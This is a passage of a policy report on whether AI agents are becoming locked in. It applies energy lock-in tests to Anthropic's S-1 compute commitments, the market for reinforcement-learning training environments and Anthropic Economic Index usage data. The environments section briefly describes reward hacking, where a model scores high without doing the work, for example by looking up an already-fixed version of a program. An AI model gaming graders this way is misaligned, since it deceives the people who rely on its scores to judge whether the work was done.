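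Gold Standard published the procedure in August 2026, so it is too early to know whether projects that pass avoid lock-in. The ten-year threshold is partly a convention. Erickson and colleagues also suggested ten years, but only as an example of a planning threshold. Still, developers know before they apply what result would count as failure, an advantage that many claims about AI lack.

### Four tests for a coal plant and for AI

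These methods suggest four tests for any asset, habit or rule that might lock people in:

| Test | Question for a coal plant | Question for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How many tonnes of emissions does it commit the country to? | How much money, work or law do people commit to agents? |
| Lifetime | How many years will it run? | How long does the asset or rule last before someone must renew it? |
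| Redeployability | Can the owner convert it or use it elsewhere? | How far could it serve augmentation tools instead? |
| Unlocking cost | What would make early replacement worthwhile? | What would it cost to make users, builders or lawmakers choose the alternative? |

The tests of scale, lifetime and unlocking cost come from Erickson and colleagues. Scale here covers both their over-committed emissions and their market shares. The redeployability test comes mainly from Economic Consulting Associates, who ask whether owners can convert an asset or find another use for it. None of these sources proposes using the tests on AI, so applying them there relies on analogy and has no track record.

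The imaginary coal plant shows how the tests fit together. Suppose it generates 5 million megawatt-hours a year, emits 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and is about halfway through a 45-year life. Its remaining lifetime is 23 years, so its scale is the 115 million tonnes that it has yet to emit. The unlocking cost is $30 a tonne, or $150 million a year. As a single payment, with future costs discounted at 10% a year, that is about $1.33 billion.

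If the owner could redeploy equipment worth $400 million, by converting or reselling it, the payment would fall to about $930 million. Economic Consulting Associates assume no such opportunity for the coal plants in their case study. They contrast these plants with diesel generators on small rural grids, which last about ten years and can serve as back-up once solar panels arrive. The generators are also often light enough to move to another site, so a country can choose diesel now and solar later without losing much.

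Timing matters even more, because before construction the same owner would have needed only $5 a tonne to choose wind. That comes to a single payment of about $250 million, and it would have avoided the full 225 million tonnes. This assumes wind cost the same then as later, and the gap would be smaller if it cost more. A foundation with $5 million could afford neither payment. A government might afford either, but it would avoid far more emissions per dollar by acting before construction.

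People also disagree about how long an asset binds its owner. *A case study of lock in to new CCGT in the UK*, an Imperial College London study of gas-fired power plants, reports that many interviewees in earlier research thought new plants would be no great obstacle to Britain's goals for 2030, because owners could pay off the construction cost quickly. Paying off the cost makes no difference in the calculation by Erickson and colleagues, since the plant is just as cheap to run afterwards. But an owner who has recovered the investment may have less reason to fight a closure, so both how long an asset can run and how long it takes to pay for itself are worth recording.

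### Where the analogy with energy fails

Power plants last for decades, while companies replace chips, AI models and software within years. Under Gold Standard's procedure, a project can skip the emissions benchmark if its technology lasts ten years or less and the developer submits the project by the end of 2030. The same rule for AI would exempt much of the industry. That would be partly justified, because frequent replacement gives buyers more chances to change course, which may well make AI less locked in than energy.

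But buyers may keep replacing old equipment with the same kind. Cars wear out fairly quickly, yet drivers tend to buy another car. Economic Consulting Associates point out that a road may have a design life of only 20 years, while the homes and businesses that grow up along it keep people dependent on driving for much longer. They also count long contracts and staff training as possible sources of lock-in. Similarly, a company might replace its AI model every year but keep the job descriptions, skills and supplier contracts it built around agents. The lifetime of those arrangements would then matter more than that of the model.

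Energy researchers can also add up emissions from cars and cement kilns, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Indicators of AI lock-in, such as dollars spent on chips, hours of delegated work and clauses in a law, have no common unit. Energy researchers have a target to measure against, too. Erickson and colleagues could call some emissions over-committed because the 2°C scenario set a limit. There is no agreement on how much of the world's AI should consist of augmentation tools, so anyone who claims that the industry has over-invested in agents has to choose a target and defend it.

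Carbon lock-in becomes certain only in retrospect. Economic Consulting Associates use the term only for a path that is carbon-intensive, costly to leave and harmful to the country's economy, and they expect confirmation to come long after the decision. Scholars likewise usually identify a dominant design, the version of a product that a whole industry ends up copying, only after it has won. At the start of 1977, for example, Betamax might have looked like the dominant design in home video. Observers can estimate much earlier what leaving a path would cost, but that estimate doesn't show whether people will regret having taken it.

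## Company filings on money committed to AI infrastructure

Infrastructure spending is the easiest of the five candidates to measure, because a company that wants to sell shares to the public has to disclose its large commitments. The most useful example is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that the developer of the Claude models filed on October 26 before a planned stock market listing. It covers both what Anthropic has promised to pay for computing power ("compute") and what customers have promised to pay Anthropic.

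### What Anthropic earns and what it owes

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, about fourteen times as much as a year earlier. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about $13.1 billion of this came from business customers who pay for what they use. Many of them can use less or leave with little or no notice, but so far they have mostly bought more. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending around nine times as much.

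The company's own obligations are much firmer. Kahn counted at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases, and up to about $750 billion including chip leases. The October prospectus left the total blank. Anthropic gave it as $895.4 billion on November 2, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports the revised total from November 10. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed a week later, so any total should be given with its date.

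Three cloud companies account for almost a third of the money. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, sets out the terms:

| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays any shortfall, and can cancel only over a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
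| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel only over a breach by Microsoft, or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

Press accounts disagree about how much Anthropic already spends on compute. Kahn reports $2.4 billion for serving customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion for research and development, for a total of $12.1 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports a total of $8.945 billion.

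The lower figure fits the later accounts better. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, put the third-quarter expense at $9.863 billion, which would bring the nine-month total to about $18.8 billion. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), an investor blog post relaying CNBC, reports that the nine-month expense rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies about the same total. Kahn's figures, which may include research costs other than computing, such as salaries, would make it about $22 billion.

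### Why contracted revenue and commitments are hard to compare

At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in *remaining performance obligations*, meaning revenue that customers have contracted for but the company has not yet recognized. Its commitments of $900.9 billion are 83 times as large, but the two figures measure different things, so the ratio alone is not cause for alarm.

Anthropic's remaining performance obligations combine deferred revenue with amounts from non-cancelable contracts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). They exclude purchases that customers are likely to make but haven't committed to, which account for most of Anthropic's sales. The obligations total $10.8 billion, equal to only about two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

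The commitments run for almost twenty years, and some may never fall due. Cape Fear Advisors found that $213.8 billion of the November 2 total was in agreements that included termination rights or depended on conditions not yet met, such as a supplier's ability to raise finance.

Anthropic expected to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion is equivalent to $67.8 billion a year, and it also has to pay staff and other costs. The company therefore has to grow or draw on its reserves, which Sean puts at $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments.

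### Sunk costs and promises

A *sunk cost* is money that its owner can no longer recover. It should not affect a rational choice. If a company has spent $1 billion on a project and would earn more from now on by dropping it, the $1 billion is no reason to continue. People often continue anyway because stopping feels like admitting to waste.

But past spending can matter even to a company that never makes this mistake, because it lowers the cost of continuing, as it did for the owner of the imaginary coal plant.

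Little of Anthropic's money is sunk in this sense. The company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). It is bound mostly by promises to make future payments. A promise it can't cancel has the same effect on its choices as money already spent, since it owes the payment whether or not it uses the capacity. Without the conditional and terminable arrangements, the November 2 total is about $682 billion.

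Some commitments can be cancelled. Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX would cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, but either side can end them on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in early 2027.

Large obligations also create pressure to earn the money back. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet these obligations. Its lenders and suppliers also have an interest in that growth. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle has about $35 billion of debt, and the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it.

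The obligations make it cheap for Anthropic to keep using computing power and give it a strong reason to sell products that use it. None of this yet favours agents over augmentation tools. Whether the products have to be agents depends on what else the equipment can do.

### Scale and lifetime

The $900.9 billion total is an enormous commitment to computing power, but Anthropic does not divide it by type of product, so it cannot be used to measure commitment to agents.

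The lifetimes range from 90 days to decades. About half of the total, $451.6 billion, falls before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. One of the longest agreements Cape Fear Advisors lists is a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts of capacity at a campus in Kentucky. Buildings and power connections last longest and depend least on what the software does. A data center that opens in 2028 will probably go through several generations of chips and many models before its lease ends.

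### How much of the spending is specific to agents

The same data center can serve an agent one minute and an augmentation tool the next, and the two often share an application. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic began merging Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, with its ordinary chat product. Users can now go from a simple question to a multi-step task within one conversation, and could presumably go back just as easily.

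If Kahn's $2.4 billion and EconoTimes' $8.945 billion are both right, serving customers took about 27% of first-half compute spending, and most of the rest probably went into developing models. A new model can power either kind of product, although spending on training environments may make it better at one than the other. Anthropic describes its purchases in similarly general terms. It said that a deal with Google and Broadcom would power its most advanced models and help it meet customer demand, and its *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services* also mentions testing and alignment research.

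The spending that is specific to agents goes mainly on what surrounds the model:

- Orchestration software divides a job into steps, passes them to one or more agents and keeps track of progress.
- Sandboxes are isolated computing environments where an agent can run code without damaging anything else.
- Identity systems give an agent its own credentials and limit what it can open or change.
- Payment systems let an agent buy things on someone's behalf.

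Some infrastructure built for agents has other uses. A programmer can test an assistant's suggestions in a sandbox, and a tool that searches company files needs permissions as much as an agent does. Orchestration software and payment systems for agents would be harder to reuse.

Anthropic says that "substantially all" of its commitments relate to compute and infrastructure, so the part that only agents can use is probably a small share. Even 1% of $900.9 billion, however, is about $9 billion. The salaries of engineers who write orchestration software would appear in research spending, not among the commitments.

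In Arthur's model, a lead was much easier to reverse when the two technologies shared parts. If nearly all of Anthropic's infrastructure can also serve augmentation tools, it should add very little to agents' lead. The headline total is therefore good evidence that the company expects people to use a great deal of AI, but it does little to show that they will have to use it through agents.

### Whether debts push sellers towards agents

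The best objection to this conclusion is that agents use far more computation per task than tools do. An agent may work for hours, reading files and checking its own results, while a tool runs only when its user asks for something. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* describes customers using more agents to complete more steps, which consumes more tokens, the small units of text that developers charge for. A company with huge computing bills would then have good reason to prefer customers who delegate.

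Large customers seem more likely than individual users to provide the revenue Anthropic needs to meet its infrastructure commitments. Rijo reports that users of Claude's enterprise product who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average. It would take at least 79 million of them to cover the $70.7 billion due in the year from September 2026. Sacra, a research firm, counts more than 11,900 large customers who together brought in $26.1 billion over twelve months, or about $2.2 million each. Most of these customers are whole organisations, and their heavy use doesn't necessarily involve agents. But Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic wants Claude to become millions of autonomous collaborators on assignments that last for weeks.

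Debts may add to this preference, depending on whether the seller has spare computing power. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a seller can help with a job in two ways. An agent uses 10 units of computing power, and the customer pays $12. An augmentation tool uses 1 unit, and the customer pays $7 because they do more of the work themselves.

| Seller's position | Gain from the agent | Gain from the tool |
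|---|---|---|
| Buys computing power as needed, at $1 a unit | $2 per job | $6 per job |
| Has idle capacity that it must pay for anyway | $12 per job | $7 per job |
| Has no spare capacity | $1.20 per unit | $7 per unit |

A seller that buys computing power as needed prefers to sell the tool. If it has committed to more computing power than it can use, the extra computation an agent needs costs it nothing, so the agent becomes the better product to sell, and the objection is right in this case. But if capacity is full, each agent job displaces ten tool jobs, and the seller does better with tools as long as enough customers want them.

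Anthropic seems to have been short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026. It used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, at a significantly higher price than it pays under its long contracts. Lorica (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO* that revenue per dollar of compute rose from about $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Sacra puts the figure at $1.72 for the third quarter, and Anthropic attributes the fall mainly to the short-term compute. A company that is short of capacity has little reason to encourage wasteful use.

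That could change from 2027 if the capacity Anthropic has ordered arrives faster than demand grows. As a precaution, the company postpones some chip orders until it knows more about its needs, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that it plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile. Part of the surplus capacity might also never appear, because nearly all of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable arrangements falls after September 2027.

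Customers can also resist. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* notes that some organisations have already pulled back because of usage costs, and an early investor made a similar point in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Falling costs are harder to interpret, because customers might respond by spending less or by delegating tasks that used to be too expensive. Anthropic says its Claude Opus 5.5 model cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5.

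### What changing course would cost

Anthropic could use the capacity under its $900.9 billion of contracts for augmentation tools, so moving the company towards them would not require anyone to buy out those contracts. The unlocking cost is the profit Anthropic would give up. In the invented example, a seller with idle capacity would need a little over $5 per job to prefer the tool, and a seller with full capacity would need nothing.

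A foundation with $5 million could therefore influence about a million jobs, but only once. The same sum would cover about 37 minutes of Anthropic's payments for the year. The money would probably do more good by helping to show that customers will pay for a particular tool, since a seller that has to fill its data centers should welcome any product people want to buy.

Most customers' contracts let them reduce their use of agents at short notice and at little cost. The prospectus cannot show how much it would then cost them to rearrange their work.

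### Cloud companies and other suppliers

Cloud companies can rent their data centers to other customers. Amazon's cloud business had a backlog of about $578 billion in customer contracts at the end of September, and Anthropic's minimum commitment made up about 19% of it. The rest includes a lot of ordinary computing unrelated to AI agents.

Smaller suppliers are more exposed. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments with each supplier's total revenue. The share was 1.5% at Amazon, 2.1% at Microsoft and 4.1% at Google's parent company, Alphabet. It was about 39% at both Broadcom and the network company Akamai, and 63% at SpaceX. At Nscale, which builds data centers for AI, the yearly commitment was about 23 times revenue. Nscale would struggle without Anthropic's payments, but it has no obvious stake in whether Anthropic earns that money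 from agents or from augmentation tools.

### What would count as a closed window

A threshold for this indicator should concern spending that ties companies or their customers to agents in particular. One reasonable rule would treat infrastructure as having closed the window if both of these were true of a leading developer:

- At least 10% of its non-cancelable commitments pay for things that augmentation tools could not use. For Anthropic, 10% of $682 billion would be about $68 billion, almost as much as it has to pay in the coming year, and few companies would willingly write off that much.
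- Non-cancelable contracts for agent products provide at least half of its expected revenue for the next year. Customers could not then move most of their spending within a year, even if a better tool appeared.

Both percentages are judgment calls, but they would be easy to check if developers reported the necessary figures. Anthropic does not publish the share of its commitments that only agents can use, but 10% is unlikely given how it describes the total. Its contracted revenue, not all of which is for agents, is $10.8 billion, or about 16% of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. By this rule, infrastructure spending had not made it too late to change how people work with AI as of late 2026.

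The contracted share of revenue is the figure most likely to rise soon. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been trying to move business customers into non-cancelable, multi-year deals that offer cheaper tokens in exchange for a fixed minimum spend. Forrester advises buyers to resist long contracts. If buyers accept the discounts anyway, remaining performance obligations should grow faster than revenue, which anyone can check in Anthropic's quarterly accounts once its shares are trading.

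## The market for reinforcement-learning environments

A data center can serve agents and augmentation tools equally well, but training makes a model better at particular ways of working. Much of that training now takes place in reinforcement-learning (RL) environments, which are simulated workplaces where models practise tasks and are scored on them. AI labs buy many of these environments from other companies. These purchases should therefore reveal more about how labs expect people and AI to divide work than spending on computing power does.

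### Learning from a copied spreadsheet

An *environment* consists of the actions a model can take and the setting that determines what those actions do. A *task* gives the model something to achieve there, and a *grader*, usually a program but sometimes another AI model, scores the result. Barber and Denain, in an early-2026 study for the research organisation Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of Excel in which a model has to make a pivot table showing revenue by region. Training on it works roughly like this:

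1. The model receives the instruction and a spreadsheet of raw sales data.
2. It clicks, types and runs commands until it treats the job as finished.
3. The grader compares the table with a correct one and gives 1 for a match or 0 for a failure.
4. The model repeats the task from the same starting point, perhaps 64 times.
5. The training software adjusts the model so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely.

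In one common method, the software compares each score with the average for the group of attempts. If 4 of the 64 attempts succeed, the average is 0.06, so each success is 0.94 above it and each failure only 0.06 below. The rare successes have a large effect on the model. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Labs therefore want tasks that their current model can barely do. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reached about 70%.

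The grader also has to be hard to cheat. Models sometimes earn a high score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might look up a later version of the program in which someone had already fixed it. Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important part of an environment's quality.

The model would get the same score in the spreadsheet exercise whether or not its user understood the table or learned anything from making it. Scale AI, which sells environments, likewise describes graders that check for measurable changes in the software. Heavy training of this kind should make a model better at finishing work alone. It may also make it a better assistant, since a model that can build a pivot table can probably guide someone else through it. Spending on environments is therefore more specific to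 agents than spending on data centers, but not exclusive to them.

### What labs pay

Most of this trade is private, so Barber and Denain relied on interviews with 18 people at environment startups, newer AI companies and leading labs, nine in calls and nine in writing. They also drew on published reports, including Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) for the price of a simple website replica.

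| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000 |
| Replica of a website | about $20,000 |
| Replica of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract with a lab | often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

The range for tasks is the best supported of these, because several interviewees agreed on it. The $300,000 figure comes from one person, and the premium for exclusive rights comes from two founders.

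The largest figure in the study comes from a September 2025 report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, while the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from the code-sharing site GitHub. The report doesn't show that Anthropic spent the money, and even $1 billion would be small beside the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing power for research and development in 2026.

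### The market in late 2026

Later deals give firmer evidence of growth. In February 2026, Scale AI reported that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved RL environments. Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, reports that by October Halluminate, a startup with nine employees, had annualised revenue in the "mid-eight figures", or very roughly $50 million, from environments for financial work. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, said that the company was profitable and that its customers included four of the top five American labs that keep their models closed.

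Larger companies have been buying smaller ones. Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI, bought the environment builder Sepal AI early in the year (Orrick, *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI*, 2026). In July it agreed to buy Deeptune, which had copied hundreds of business applications. Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, reports that the price was undisclosed and that Mercor's annualised revenue had reached $2 billion in June. Mercor also sells other kinds of training data, so its revenue is a poor measure of this market. The Deeptune purchase had closed by November, when Mercor raised another $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, partly to build more environments.

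Investors have backed several other suppliers. Bespoke Labs, which simulates whole firms with their code, support tickets and email, has raised $40 million (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, reports that Patronus AI has raised $50 million and that micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on company data for similar environments. These sums show that investors expect demand to continue, though some of the money may go to other products.

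Nearly all of these companies describe the same purpose. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that "every job in the economy will need its own agents". For example, a test that Halluminate released in August gave seven leading models 88 tasks based on real private-equity deals. One task was to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes, some of which superseded others. The best model scored 51% on average. Deal professionals wrote and reviewed the tasks, but the models worked on them alone. In this market, people mostly supply the expertise for tasks and graders, and few environments seem to include them as users.

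### How quickly environments go out of date

A large stock of environments would do little to lock anyone in if it soon lost its value. Wu estimates that Halluminate's environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to stay useful for training, which would make them 8 to 16 times as complex after two years. He benefits if labs believe they need new environments, but his estimate fits how training works, because a model learns nothing from a task it always passes.

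The copied software stays useful for longer than the tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website replicas, and that labs pay for them once and reuse them for later models. Labs also save records of earlier attempts at agent tasks and use them to train new models, so those attempts can still influence a new model after the original tasks have become too easy.

Developers of augmentation tools could also use much of that software. A copy of Excel works the same way whether a model builds the table or advises the person building it. The tasks and graders would have to change, because they define success as finished work. *Mercor to acquire Deeptune* (Foody, 2026) describes the software, tasks and graders as separate parts, with Deeptune building the software and Mercor's experts building the tasks and graders. A supplier organised like this could presumably attach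 new tasks to existing software.

Labs therefore seem to replace the parts most specific to agents most often. Each replacement is a chance to buy something different, although a lab may well keep buying the same kind of task. Suppliers have trained their staff and designed their quality checks around work that a grader can score without a user, and those habits could outlast any single environment.

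### Taking orders and helping

Barber and Denain found growing interest in environments where a model and a user exchange several messages. A model could learn to collaborate in these environments, but it can also learn to take instructions better while still doing all the work. Kourabi and Patel describe combining copies of Slack, a browser and a code editor, so that the model can be asked to change a feature halfway through a job. In *SpeakRL* (2025), an agent arranges restaurants, hotels and trains for a simulated user whose goals it cannot see, so it has to ask questions. The user provides information, but the agent makes the bookings, and the task counts as complete when it returns the correct booking numbers.

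Counting multi-turn environments would overstate interest in augmentation. It is better to check whether each environment's grader scores what the model produced or what the person became able to do.

Simulated users add another difficulty because they must behave like real ones. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model, changing only the simulated user. The simplest was a language model told to play a person. Another had learned from messages that real people had sent to chatbots. In a study with 283 participants, people preferred the assistant trained with the role-player over the original model 51% of the time, no better than chance, and preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulated user over the original 58% of the time.

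The gain was modest. On a separate set of real requests, the more realistic simulated user helped most with creative writing, role-play and editing, and made no clear difference in mathematics or coding. Training also rewarded good replies rather than what users could do afterwards. Still, the experiment suggests that a funder that saved money on simulated users could end up with an assistant no better than the one it started with. *MIMESIS* (2026) tries to make simulated users more realistic by also training them on people's own accounts of why they sent a message and how they reacted to the answer.

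Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) come closer to rewarding help in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Their coding assistant learns to write the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. Suppose a language model gives the next four words of a program probabilities of 90%, 80%, 50% and 20%, and the cut-off for their combined probability is 10%. The first three words together come to 36% and all four to about 7%, so the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

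Ellis and colleagues tested the assistant with 18 people, who preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. The study is small and covers only coding. But the method learns from programs that people have already written, so it doesn't need a simulated user or a purchased environment. Labs could therefore train models to leave decisions to people without any sign of it in the market for environments.

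### Scoring people and AI together

Tests of how well people work with AI could also become training material, since benchmarks, like reinforcement-learning environments, need tasks and graders. *UpBench* (2025) describes a proposal by Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve problems together. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues that scoring human-AI teams would encourage skills that current benchmarks undervalue, such as asking a colleague useful questions or helping them learn.

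*CentaurEval* (2025) applied the idea to programming. Software engineers solved 20% of its tasks alone and 30% with AI, while the AI alone solved none. Results were similar for machine-learning engineers and data scientists. The benchmark deliberately used problems that AI could hardly ever solve alone, and models have improved a lot since, so the advantage of working together may now be smaller. Still, the results show that a grader can measure what a human-AI team achieves.

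Training with real people would be slow and expensive, however. The engineers working with AI took about 43 minutes per task. Training a model on 500 such tasks, with 64 attempts at each, would take 32,000 sessions and about 23,000 hours of people's time. At $50 an hour, one round of training would cost more than $1.1 million in wages. Most of the training would therefore have to use simulated users, though real people can check whether it worked.

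### What a first set of tasks would cost

A funder could still commission a set of tasks that reward helping a person. Take 500 tasks set in copies of five software products, priced with the figures from Epoch's study:

| Item | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks at $200 to $2,000 each | $0.1 million | $1.0 million |
| Five replicas at $20,000 to $300,000 each | $0.1 million | $1.5 million |
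| Training compute at $2,400 per task | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Total | $1.4 million | $3.7 million |

A foundation with $5 million could afford this, whereas it could do almost nothing to change spending on data centers. But the estimate for compute is rough. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) multiplied 64 attempts by 500,000 tokens each and a price of $15 per million tokens to get $480 per task, or $2,400 if a lab uses the task in five training runs. The number of tokens was a projection for 2026, and the price was what customers paid for the Grok 4 model, which may be well above a lab's own cost. All three also work for Mechanize, a company that sells environments, and they were arguing that labs should pay more for good ones.

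If a lab agreed to use the tasks, it would probably pay for the compute, which would reduce the funder's share to between $200,000 and $2.5 million. Renting existing replicas from a supplier could reduce that share further.

If the tasks went out of date as fast as Wu says, the funder would need three or four sets over two years. If it bought the replicas only once and prices stayed the same, the total including compute would rise to between $4.0 million and $10.3 million. More complex tasks would probably cost more than that. Rights could also be expensive, because a funder would want every lab to have the tasks for free, and a supplier that expected to sell them several times might ask for something like the exclusive price. At 4 to 5 times the normal rate, the first set of tasks and replicas would cost between $0.8 million and $12.5 million before compute.

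The table also leaves out the work of making the tasks good enough to use. One founder told Barber and Denain that maintaining quality while increasing output was the main bottleneck, and a researcher at a lab complained of buggy website copies that were useless for training. Building the simulated users would require data from real conversations, and the funder would have to pay for trials with real people to find out whether the training helped.

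### Persuading a lab to train on the result

This spending would matter only if a lab used the tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs favour work that is valuable and easy to quantify, and a finished spreadsheet is easier to score than an improvement in the user's abilities. A set of 500 tasks would also be a tiny part of a lab's training, so it would have little effect unless the lab gave it extra weight.

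Labs buy environments from new companies. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic is often the first customer of such companies and sometimes advises them on how to build environments, partly because having many suppliers keeps prices down. Anthropic requires suppliers to follow particular technical standards in most domains. A funder would need to learn these standards before commissioning an environment.

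A funder could also start without a leading lab. Foody points out that companies can take a capable open model and train it further with a fraction of the resources that leading labs need. If people did better work with the resulting model, or could do more on their own after using it, the funder would have evidence to show the labs. The funder would still need to persuade a lab, because far fewer people would use this model than use ChatGPT or Claude.

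One reasonable rule would treat this market as having closed the window for a funder of this size if both of the following were true:

- For two years running, less than 1% of what leading labs spend on environments goes to tasks that score what a person achieves. At a lab spending $1 billion a year, 1% would be $10 million, enough to keep about two sets of 500 tasks up to date at the higher prices. A lab that spent less than that would hardly be trying.
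- At least three leading labs turn down a free set of tasks that has already worked in a trial with real users. Paying for more tasks would then be pointless, because cost would not be what was stopping the labs.

No published figure shows whether the first condition holds. Epoch or another research group could repeat the interviews each year and ask what share of tasks include a user, and what share are scored on the user's own results. To test the second condition, somebody would have to build the tasks and offer them.

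## Usage records and surveys on how far agents are built into work

Even if labs train their models mainly to finish tasks alone, people don't have to use them that way. Records of people's conversations with AI show how much work they hand over to it, and in surveys organisations report what they do with agents. Both are better evidence of how widely people use agents than of how hard it would be for them to stop.

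### How Anthropic sorts conversations

The most useful public series is the Anthropic Economic Index. For each edition up to March 2026, Anthropic took a sample of conversations with Claude and had a Claude model sort them into five types. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, define the types as follows:

| Type | What the user does | Group |
|---|---|---|
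| Directive | Hands over a task, with minimal back-and-forth | Automated |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Automated |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmented |
| Task iteration | Works through a task together with Claude | Augmented |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Augmented |

A conversation can count as highly automated without an autonomous agent doing the work. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French, which counts because the user hands over the whole task, although Claude has few decisions to make. The label "augmented" is just as loose. A request for a football score is a request for information, so it seems to fit the definition of learning and count as augmented. Yet the answer hardly extends what the user can do.

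### The series from January 2025 to June 2026

Anthropic reports separately on Claude.ai, its chat product, and on its API (application programming interface), which companies and developers use to connect Claude to their own software.

| Sample | Augmented, Claude.ai | Automated, Claude.ai | Directive conversations within the automated share | Automated, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% | no sample |
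| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% | about 75% |
| February 2026 | 53% | 44% | between 29% and 38% | sharply lower |

Automated use overtook augmented use in August 2025, but augmented use was ahead again by November. Anthropic suggested in January 2026 that new features, such as file creation and memory, might have encouraged people to collaborate more. It still thought the underlying trend was towards automation, because the automated share was higher than at the start of 2025. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported another slight rise in augmented use. The exact shares for February come from an unofficial summary, businessdatasolutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026).

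Some of this movement may come from changes in measurement. Anthropic changed the Claude model that sorts conversations for the August sample, and changed it again for November. When Appel and colleagues sorted the August conversations with the older model, the automated share was 45% instead of 49%, a difference as large as the fall from August to November. Anthropic says switching models tends to have a modest effect, but the changes in the series are modest too. Only the rise in directive use from 27% to 39% looks too large to dismiss as a measurement effect, and Appel and colleagues still found a significant rise with the older model.

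A change in the mix of users can also shift the directive share. In February 2026, according to businessdatasolutions, 29.4% of conversations were directive among people who had joined at least six months earlier, compared with 38.1% among newer users. If newer users went from 30% of all conversations to 70%, the overall directive share would rise from 32.0% to 35.5% without anyone changing their habits. Something like this may have happened, since Anthropic noticed more casual users signing up around February.

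The fall in automated API use is the hardest change to interpret, partly because the text of the March edition gives no figure for it. By then, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had grown to a large share of API traffic, and it splits a job into many small requests. Anthropic analyses each request and its response in isolation. If a programmer delegates one repair and Claude Code makes 40 requests to complete it, the sample may contain several of those requests but no sign that a person handed over the whole job. The drop could therefore reflect how the software divides its work, or a real change in how companies use Claude.

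The June 2026 edition interrupted the series. Anthropic replaced the one-week samples with continuous sampling and began classifying what each conversation produced, such as a report or an app. The main report gave no new overall split between automated and augmented use. In mid-November, Anthropic's web page for the index still listed its last update as June 26.

### What a falling share means for lock-in

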